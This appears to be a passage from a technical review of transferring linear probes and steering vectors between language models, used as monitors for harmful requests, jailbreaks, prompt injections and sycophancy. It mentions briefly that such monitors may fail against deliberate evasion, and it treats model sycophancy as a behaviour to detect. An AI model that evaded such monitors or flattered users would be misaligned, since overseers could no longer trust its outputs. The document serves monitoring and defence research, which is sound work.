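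Transferring a single steering vector rarely saves work for a developer who has labelled examples. The developer can run a hundred French and English sentences through the new model and get a native mean difference immediately. Transferring the vector requires anchor texts, a fitted map and a new choice of strength, and the developer still has to test the result. Fitting a map is worthwhile when there are dozens of vectors to move, when the original examples are no longer available, or when a vector took a lot of effort to make, as Vitenko's did.

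## Can a probe trained on one model monitor another?

A misuse monitor is harder to rebuild for a new model than a steering vector for French, because the labelled examples of misuse may be private or already deleted. Moving the old probe to the new model would avoid new labelling if it still ranks texts correctly there.

### Probes without a map

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and the same number of layers, so a probe trained on one can run on the other unchanged. Bakker and Louizos tried this, and the probes performed at chance. So equal dimensions alone can't explain any successful transfer between these two models.

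*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (Cadile, 2025) reports a seemingly similar result. Cadile computed a mean-difference probe for empathy in each of three models, and each probe separated empathic from task-focused texts almost perfectly at its best layer. On 12 further texts written by Phi-3, Phi-3's own probe correlated with human ratings at 0.71. The correlation was −0.06 for Qwen2.5-7B's probe and 0.18 for the probe from Dolphin, a version of Llama-3.1-8B without safety training. Cadile concludes that probe directions are specific to each model.

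However, the three models have different widths, and each probe scored the texts using only its own model's hidden states. Mismatched coordinates therefore can't explain the disagreement. The probes may have learned different things from their 35 pairs of training texts. The sample is also very small. With 12 texts, the 95% confidence interval around a correlation of 0.18 runs from about −0.44 to 0.68.

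### Rotating a probe into a new model

In *Train Once, Transfer Where?*, Alpman and Altun (2026) tested probe transfer with a fitted map on all 30 ordered pairs of six models. The models had 4 to 12 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Gemma, Llama and OLMo families. For each pair, they ran 600 unlabelled sentences from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset based on Wikipedia, through both models, then fitted a rotation $R$ between the hidden states at 60% of each model's depth. A probe $w$ in model A becomes $Rw$ in model B, so the new monitor takes one dot product per prompt.

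The table shows how mean-difference probes performed. The last two columns give the moved probe's above-chance AUROC (AUROC minus 0.5) as a share of that of B's own mean-difference probe.

| What the probe separates | Moved probe, first 12 pairs | B's own probe, first 12 pairs | Share kept, first 12 pairs | Share kept, other 18 pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests (hh-rlhf) | 0.978 | 0.980 | 99.5% | 99.0% |
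| Unsafe requests and safe ones that sound unsafe (XSTest) | 0.970 | 0.976 | 98.8% | 96.5% |
| Hard and easy maths problems (MATH-500) | 0.776 | 0.787 | 94.6% | 94.4% |
| True and false answers (TruthfulQA) | 0.824 | 0.873 | 85.6% | 86.6% |

The percentages depend on which probe the moved probe is compared with. On the maths problems, it keeps 95% of the above-chance AUROC of a probe that is itself weak. On TruthfulQA, a discriminant trained on B outperformed B's mean-difference probe, reaching an AUROC of 0.93, and the moved probe keeps about three quarters of the discriminant's above-chance AUROC.

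The XSTest row is the most informative about whether models share directions or only subspaces. Its safe prompts use the vocabulary of dangerous ones, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. If the rotation had only placed the probe somewhere in a broad subspace for danger, the probe should have confused safe and dangerous prompts. The probes were also trained on a different dataset, JailbreakBench, so they transferred across datasets as well as models.

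Even so, the moved directions often lay far from the native ones. On the maths problems, their cosine was only about 0.13. To see how much of the gap was noise, Alpman and Altun split the training data in half and computed each probe twice. If $c_A$ and $c_B$ are the cosines between the two estimates within each model, and $c_{AB}$ is the average cosine between a moved estimate and a native one from the other half, the corrected agreement is

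$$\rho^* = \frac{c_{AB}}{\sqrt{c_A c_B}} .$$

They then divided this by the highest value possible with a map fitted on 600 texts. A result of 1 would mean that noise and the limits of the map explain the whole gap. For mean differences in the first 12 pairs, the results were 0.63 for harmful requests, 0.51 for XSTest, 0.37 for TruthfulQA and 0.21 for maths, so part of the gap remains after these corrections.

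A probe can work despite a low cosine because a few directions account for most of the variation in hidden states. Suppose the states have a variance of 100 along one axis and 1 along another, and the two coordinates are uncorrelated. The probes $(1, 3)$ and $(1, -3)$ have a cosine of −0.8, but their scores have a correlation of

$$\frac{100 - 9}{100 + 9} = 0.83 .$$

For monitoring, two models' probe directions need to agree only along the dimensions in which the monitored texts vary. This agreement is enough to keep most of the probe's AUROC, even though it is weaker than what direction-level universality requires.

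### Why maps with a better fit transferred probes worse

Alpman and Altun also tried ridge regression, neural networks and a rotation that first evens out the variances. These maps predicted hidden states on held-out SQuAD sentences better than the plain rotation, with cosines of 0.66 to 0.71 compared with 0.60. But they transferred probes worse, with an average AUROC over the four tasks of 0.81 to 0.85, compared with 0.88 for the plain rotation. With 20,000 sentences, the plain rotation reached 0.89 and the best alternative 0.87, so a shortage of anchor texts can't fully explain the difference.

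The squared error rewards a map for getting the high-variance directions right, while a concept may depend on others. To isolate the effect, suppose that A and B are identical. The right map then leaves every vector unchanged, and Procrustes finds it. Ridge regression instead multiplies each principal direction of the anchor texts by

$$\frac{s}{s+\lambda},$$

where $s$ is the sum of squares along that direction. With $\lambda = 10$, a direction with $s = 100$ keeps 91% of its length and one with $s = 1$ keeps 9%. A probe that weights the two equally, $(1, 1)$, becomes $(0.91, 0.09)$, which almost ignores the second direction. The reconstruction error hardly suffers, because the anchor texts barely vary along that direction.

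Alpman and Altun measured this effect in real models. The top quarter of the principal directions held 97% of the variance in SQuAD sentences, but 20% of the squared length of the native TruthfulQA probes lay outside that quarter, as did 40% of the squared length of the maths probes. Ridge regression shrank the bottom quarter about seven times as much as the top quarter. With 20,000 sentences, the rotated probes had an average cosine of 0.43 with the native ones, compared with 0.07 to 0.14 for probes transferred by the other maps.

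This is a good reason not to choose a map by its fit on the anchor texts, but it doesn't show that a rotation is always best. Sadeghi and Becker tried both a rotation and ridge regression for moving probes between their Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. The two did about equally well in 10 of 12 cases. In the other two, where they moved sentiment probes into Gemma, ridge regression kept 86% and 91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC, while the rotation kept only 57% and 76%.

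### Why mean differences travelled best

When Alpman and Altun used a rotation to transfer probes between models, mean-difference probes did at least as well as logistic regression probes on all four tasks. The difference was negligible for harmful requests, but mean-difference probes had an AUROC of 0.97 on XSTest, compared with 0.91 for logistic regression, and 0.78 on the maths problems, compared with 0.70.

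Logistic regression, like the discriminant, can give a lot of weight to directions along which hidden states vary little. Those directions are hard to estimate, so two halves of the same training data give quite different probes. For a strongly covariance-adjusted discriminant, the cosine between the two probes was 0.08 to 0.18, compared with 0.78 to 0.97 for the mean difference. Low-variance directions also match less well between models, which makes transfer harder. Alpman and Altun took the principal directions of within-class variation in A and measured how well B's rotated hidden states reproduced A's scores along them. High-variance directions matched better in every pair and every task.

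On TruthfulQA, increasing the number of training examples from 30 to 300 raised the discriminant's AUROC in its own model from 0.83 to 0.89 but lowered it in other models from 0.72 to 0.62. The covariance adjustment was fairly strong and held fixed. The extra data apparently led the probe to fit details found only in its own model. This is awkward for developers, who usually tune a probe to maximise its score on the model at hand.

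The explanation isn't complete. Alpman and Altun predicted that the advantage of mean differences over logistic regression would shrink as the training set grew, but it didn't on any of the four tasks. And when they trained probes on one set of prompt injections (instructions hidden in a text to hijack a model) and tested them on another, logistic regression transferred better, with an AUROC of 0.83 compared with 0.78 for mean differences.

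Sadeghi and Becker's results for Gemma are a stronger exception. Gemma's mean differences had AUROCs of only 0.60 for truthfulness and 0.63 for sentiment in Gemma itself, and 0.52 to 0.58 in other models. Gemma probes with a moderate covariance adjustment transferred well. A developer should therefore check that the mean difference works in the source model before using it as the default.

### Anchor distances instead of a map

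Bakker and Louizos's probes take as input a text's angles to a list of anchor texts, so they need no fitted map between models. The shares below compare a probe moved from another model with an anchor-based probe trained on the receiving model.

| What the probe predicts | Share of above-chance AUROC kept |
|---|---|
| Which option the model will choose in a quiz | 99.1% |
| Which option is correct | 90.7% |
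| Whether the model's solution to a maths problem will be correct | 88.1% |
| Whether a safety classifier will label the model's reply unsafe | 85.0% |

These figures depend on a selection step. For each receiving model, Bakker and Louizos chose the source probe that did best on the other source models, which requires labelled data from several models. Without this selection, the AUROC for maths solutions fell from 0.780 to 0.752, and the share kept fell from 88% to 79%.

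The averages also hide complete failures. On the two-option version of TruthfulQA, every probe transferred to Llama-3.2-3B performed near chance, although a probe trained on that model worked well. Transferred probes for correct maths solutions reached an AUROC of only 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, compared with about 0.79 for a probe trained on it. Yet quiz probes transferred to the same model reached 0.94. A successful transfer on one task therefore doesn't guarantee that a probe for another task will transfer, even between the same two models.

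In one control, Bakker and Louizos hid which anchor in one model corresponded to which in the other, then tried to recover the pairing from the distances among the anchors. Only 21% of the matches were correct (chance was 0.16%), but the safety probes they transferred kept more than 90% of their AUROC. Many wrong matches probably paired an anchor with a similar text. If so, these probes depend more on the broad arrangement of texts than on their exact positions, which is closer to a shared subspace than to shared directions. The 90% figure makes the transfer look better than it was, because AUROC is 0.5 at chance. An AUROC that falls from 0.86 to 0.77 keeps 90% of its value but only about three quarters of its margin over chance.

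Alpman and Altun compared this method with their own. Averaged over the four tasks in their first table, moved mean differences had a typical AUROC of 0.88, while the anchor method with logistic regression had 0.71. When both methods used logistic regression, the scores were 0.82 and 0.71, which narrowed the gap from 0.17 to 0.11.

This comparison comes from the paper that proposed the rotation, and its conditions favoured that method. It used SQuAD sentences as anchors, whereas Bakker and Louizos designed their method for anchors from the monitored task. The SQuAD anchors still supported good probes within a single model, but a fair comparison would give both methods the same task-related texts.

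### Reading transfers more reliably than steering

Sadeghi and Becker moved probes and steering vectors between models using maps fitted on the same 12,800 neutral texts. They moved probes with the transpose of the reverse map and steering vectors by a different rule, in 12 cases covering three models and two concepts. The moved probes kept 81% to 91% of the native probe's above-chance AUROC. The moved steering vectors, which were mean differences, had 44% to 93% of the native steering effect, and this share was lower than the probe's in 11 of the 12 cases.

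The choice of rule mattered a great deal. Probes moved into Gemma by the rule for steering vectors kept between −10% and 17% of the above-chance AUROC, instead of 86% to 91%.

Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance that a share of at least 0.8 would count as strong and one below 0.5 as weak. Under these rules, nine of the 12 cases were inconclusive, because every probe passed the 0.8 mark but nine steering effects fell between the two thresholds.

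Part of the difference comes from the scale of the AUROC, which flattens near 1. If both classes are Gaussian with equal variance and their averages lie $d'$ standard deviations apart, then

$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt 2}\right),$$

where $\Phi$ is the standard normal distribution function. A probe with an AUROC of 0.97 has a $d'$ of 2.66. If a third of this separation disappears, the AUROC falls only to about 0.89, which still counts as keeping 84%. Measured by $d'$, the moved probes kept 65% to 79%, more than the steering vectors in 9 of the 12 cases instead of 11. Sadeghi and Becker also note that the maps fitted the concept texts worse than neutral text, so some of the steering loss may come from the maps. The tendency is plausible but rests on three models.

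### When the label depends on the model

Alpman and Altun found that probes for sycophancy transferred less well between models than probes for harmful requests. Unlike the harmfulness of a request, whether a model gives in to a user's opinion depends on the model. They used 32 claims and four models, and labelled a prompt positive if the model changed its answer to match the user's view. On transfer, the AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.71 for mean differences and from 0.82 to 0.62 for logistic regression.

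To find out why, they also checked how well A's probe, still running on A's hidden states, predicted B's behaviour. On prompts where the user contradicted both models' own answers, the mean-difference results were:

| Whose hidden states the probe reads | Whose behaviour it predicts | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| A's | A's | 0.913 |
| A's | B's | 0.800 |
| B's, after the rotation | B's | 0.798 |

On these prompts, almost all of the loss appears before the probe is moved to B, because the two models often give in on different prompts. Their labels agreed on 70% of the prompts, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). After the move, the probe predicted B's behavior from B's own hidden states no better than it had from A's. It probably detects how strongly a prompt invites agreement, rather than B's own inclination to agree. Over all 300 test prompts, however, about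 two thirds of the loss came from the move itself, though with wide uncertainty. Logistic regression lost a lot of performance in the move on both sets of prompts.

Properties of the model can transfer as well as properties of the text. Bakker and Louizos's most successful probe predicted which option a model was about to choose, which depends entirely on the model. The probe uses the hidden state just before the answer, when the model has presumably settled on a letter.

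Sadeghi and Becker's probe for questions that a model can't answer also transferred well, keeping 89% to 96% of the above-chance AUROC, and the models agreed more often on which questions they couldn't answer (kappa 0.56 to 0.65). So a developer who wants to reuse a behaviour monitor on another model should first measure how often the two models behave alike on the same prompts. If they rarely do, the monitor needs labels from the new model.

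### Film reviews and Wikipedia

Lee and Kondor moved 11 probes from Qwen2.5-7B to other models by aligning only the directions the probes respond to. In Mistral-7B, the moved sentiment probe reached an AUROC of 0.972 and the toxicity probe 0.926, both close to their values in the source model. The jailbreaking probe's AUROC fell from 0.974 to 0.669. In a model with random weights, four of five probes were near chance.

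Lee and Kondor's results seem to conflict with Alpman and Altun's on how much the anchor texts matter. They found that maps fitted on film reviews transferred sentiment at 0.966 but safety concepts at only 0.52 to 0.60. Alpman and Altun fitted their maps on Wikipedia text, which isn't about safety either, and transferred safety probes at 0.97 or higher.

The experiments differ in several ways. Lee and Kondor used ridge regression, while Alpman and Altun mainly used a rotation. This can't be the whole explanation, because Alpman and Altun's safety probes still reached 0.93 on XSTest and 0.97 on hh-rlhf when they used ridge regression with 600 SQuAD sentences.

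Restricting the alignment to the probes' own directions shouldn't matter either. With the same penalty $\lambda$, predicting A's whole hidden state and then applying the probe $w$ gives the same scores as predicting the probe's scores directly:

$$w^\top W = (Yw)^\top (XX^\top + \lambda I)^{-1} X .$$

Here the rows of $X$ are B's hidden states, the rows of $Y$ are A's, and $W$ maps B's states to A's. Lee and Kondor compared the two approaches and got identical results for the probes in the bank.

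Alpman and Altun's results show that 600 sentences are enough. The choice of models may matter for particular concepts, such as jailbreaking in Mistral. But in their main experiment, Lee and Kondor transferred the concept of toxicity from Qwen2.5-7B to four other models with scores of 0.93 to 0.97, so models are unlikely to be incompatible in general.

The texts are therefore the most likely cause. Film reviews vary a lot in sentiment but hardly at all in whether they ask for something dangerous, so fitting a map on them gives little evidence about where the new model represents danger. Wikipedia, by contrast, covers wars, crimes, drugs and diseases. Alpman and Altun's other results also suggest that variety matters. On the second set of prompt injections, 600 SQuAD sentences gave an AUROC of 0.78 and 5,000 gave 0.85, while a mixture of 600 texts from prose, code, dialogue and ten other languages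 gave 0.89.

A small factorial experiment could settle the question. It would fit both a ridge map and a rotation on film reviews, then on an equal number of SQuAD sentences, using the same safety and sentiment probes and the same pairs of models throughout. If the choice of text explains the failure, both maps should fail on safety when fitted on film reviews and work when fitted on SQuAD. If the rotation works on safety even when fitted on film reviews, the main problem is that ridge regression shrinks low-variance directions. A third set, which adds a few dozen unlabelled harmful requests to the film reviews, would test whether that little coverage is enough.

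### Checking coverage before moving a probe

A developer can test coverage without labels if the old model is still available. The developer runs both models on texts that resemble the expected traffic and were not used to fit the map, then correlates the old probe's scores with the moved probe's scores. A low correlation means that the map has lost the information the probe uses. A high correlation is reassuring only if the texts include some examples of the concept, because agreement on harmless texts is weak evidence of agreement on harmful ones.

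Other checks are less direct. Bakker and Louizos measured the distance from each new text to its nearest anchor. Texts from real conversations lay further from anchors taken from a curated safety dataset, and transfer from that dataset to the conversations was weaker. Alpman and Altun measured how much of a probe lies in the space spanned by the leading anchor directions, but this didn't predict how well the probe would transfer.

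Lee and Kondor use the in-span fraction, which measures how much of a new probe lies in the span of the probes already in the bank. For a probe that detects privacy violations, the fraction was 1.4% with a bank of eight probes. Transferring only the in-span part of this probe to Mistral gave an AUROC of 0.68, while mapping the whole hidden state gave 0.93.

In the paper's terms, a concept is a "silent failure" when its in-span fraction is below 5% but a map of the whole state carries it to every receiving model with an AUROC of at least 0.75. With the full bank, this applied to 24% of the 21 concepts. The name is misleading because these monitors worked. A low in-span fraction is a reason to test a probe before relying on it, but is not enough reason to discard it.

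### Setting a new threshold

A transferred probe also needs a new threshold, even if its AUROC is high. Alpman and Altun set a threshold that flagged 5% of the harmless prompts in a prompt-injection dataset. The same threshold flagged 31% of the safe prompts in XSTest. The receiving model's own probe flagged 27%, so most of the increase came from the change in texts rather than the transfer.

The solution is to choose the threshold using harmless traffic similar to what the monitor will process, which requires no examples of misuse. With 125 safe XSTest prompts for calibration, the moved mean-difference probe flagged the intended 5% of other safe prompts and caught 81% of unsafe ones. The native probe caught 86% and a moved logistic probe only 51%, so the difference between the two moved probes was larger than their AUROCs suggested.

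A sample of 125 prompts is still small. Only about six of them lie above a threshold set for a 5% false alarm rate, and the actual rate exceeded 10% in some of Alpman and Altun's random splits. A threshold for 1% would depend on one or two prompts.

Low false-alarm rates matter because misuse is rare. In the prompt-injection dataset, a moved probe caught 85% of attacks at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one prompt in a thousand is an attack, then the share of alarms that are real is

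$$\frac{0.001 \times 0.85}{0.001 \times 0.85 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8\% .$$

### When to retrain instead

If the labelled texts still exist, Alpman and Altun recommend running them through the new model and training a new probe, which takes little compute and usually works better than moving the old one. Moving a probe is mainly useful when the texts are gone, or when another organisation holds them and can share only the probe.

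Even then, a few labels from the new model may be enough. Alpman and Altun found that a moved probe was worth at most 4 such labels on XSTest, about 20 on hh-rlhf and TruthfulQA, and 57 on the maths problems. These figures are rough, and another run gave 28 for hh-rlhf and 13 for TruthfulQA. Averaging the moved mean differences from several model families raised the value to more than 64 labels on two of the tasks, but raised AUROC by less than 0.02.

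Lee and Kondor report a much higher value. Their moved probes for toxicity and sentiment matched or beat new probes trained on 500 labels from the receiving model. The rarity of positive examples probably explains part of the difference for toxicity. Only about 7.5% of their dataset was toxic, so 500 labels included roughly 38 toxic texts. A developer should therefore count the positive examples available, not just the labels. If misuse is so rare that finding 50 cases would take months, the developer can use a moved probe in the meantime.

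Some tasks may not need a probe. On Lee and Kondor's jailbreaking data, a classifier that only counted words and word pairs scored 0.98, while the probe they moved to Mistral scored 0.67. But on toxicity, the classifier fell from 0.90 to 0.75 after they removed the test texts with the most telling words, while the probe they moved to Qwen2.5-3B stayed above 0.95. Good results on ordinary traffic also don't show that a probe, whether moved or trained on the monitored model, will still work when people deliberately try to evade it.

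Alpman and Altun also moved probes through an intermediate model, with a separate rotation for each step. In the median case, these two-step moves kept at least 96% of the above-chance AUROC of a direct move, but in the worst case they kept only 47%. A developer who replaces models regularly should therefore keep the labelled texts, or at least the original model and probe.
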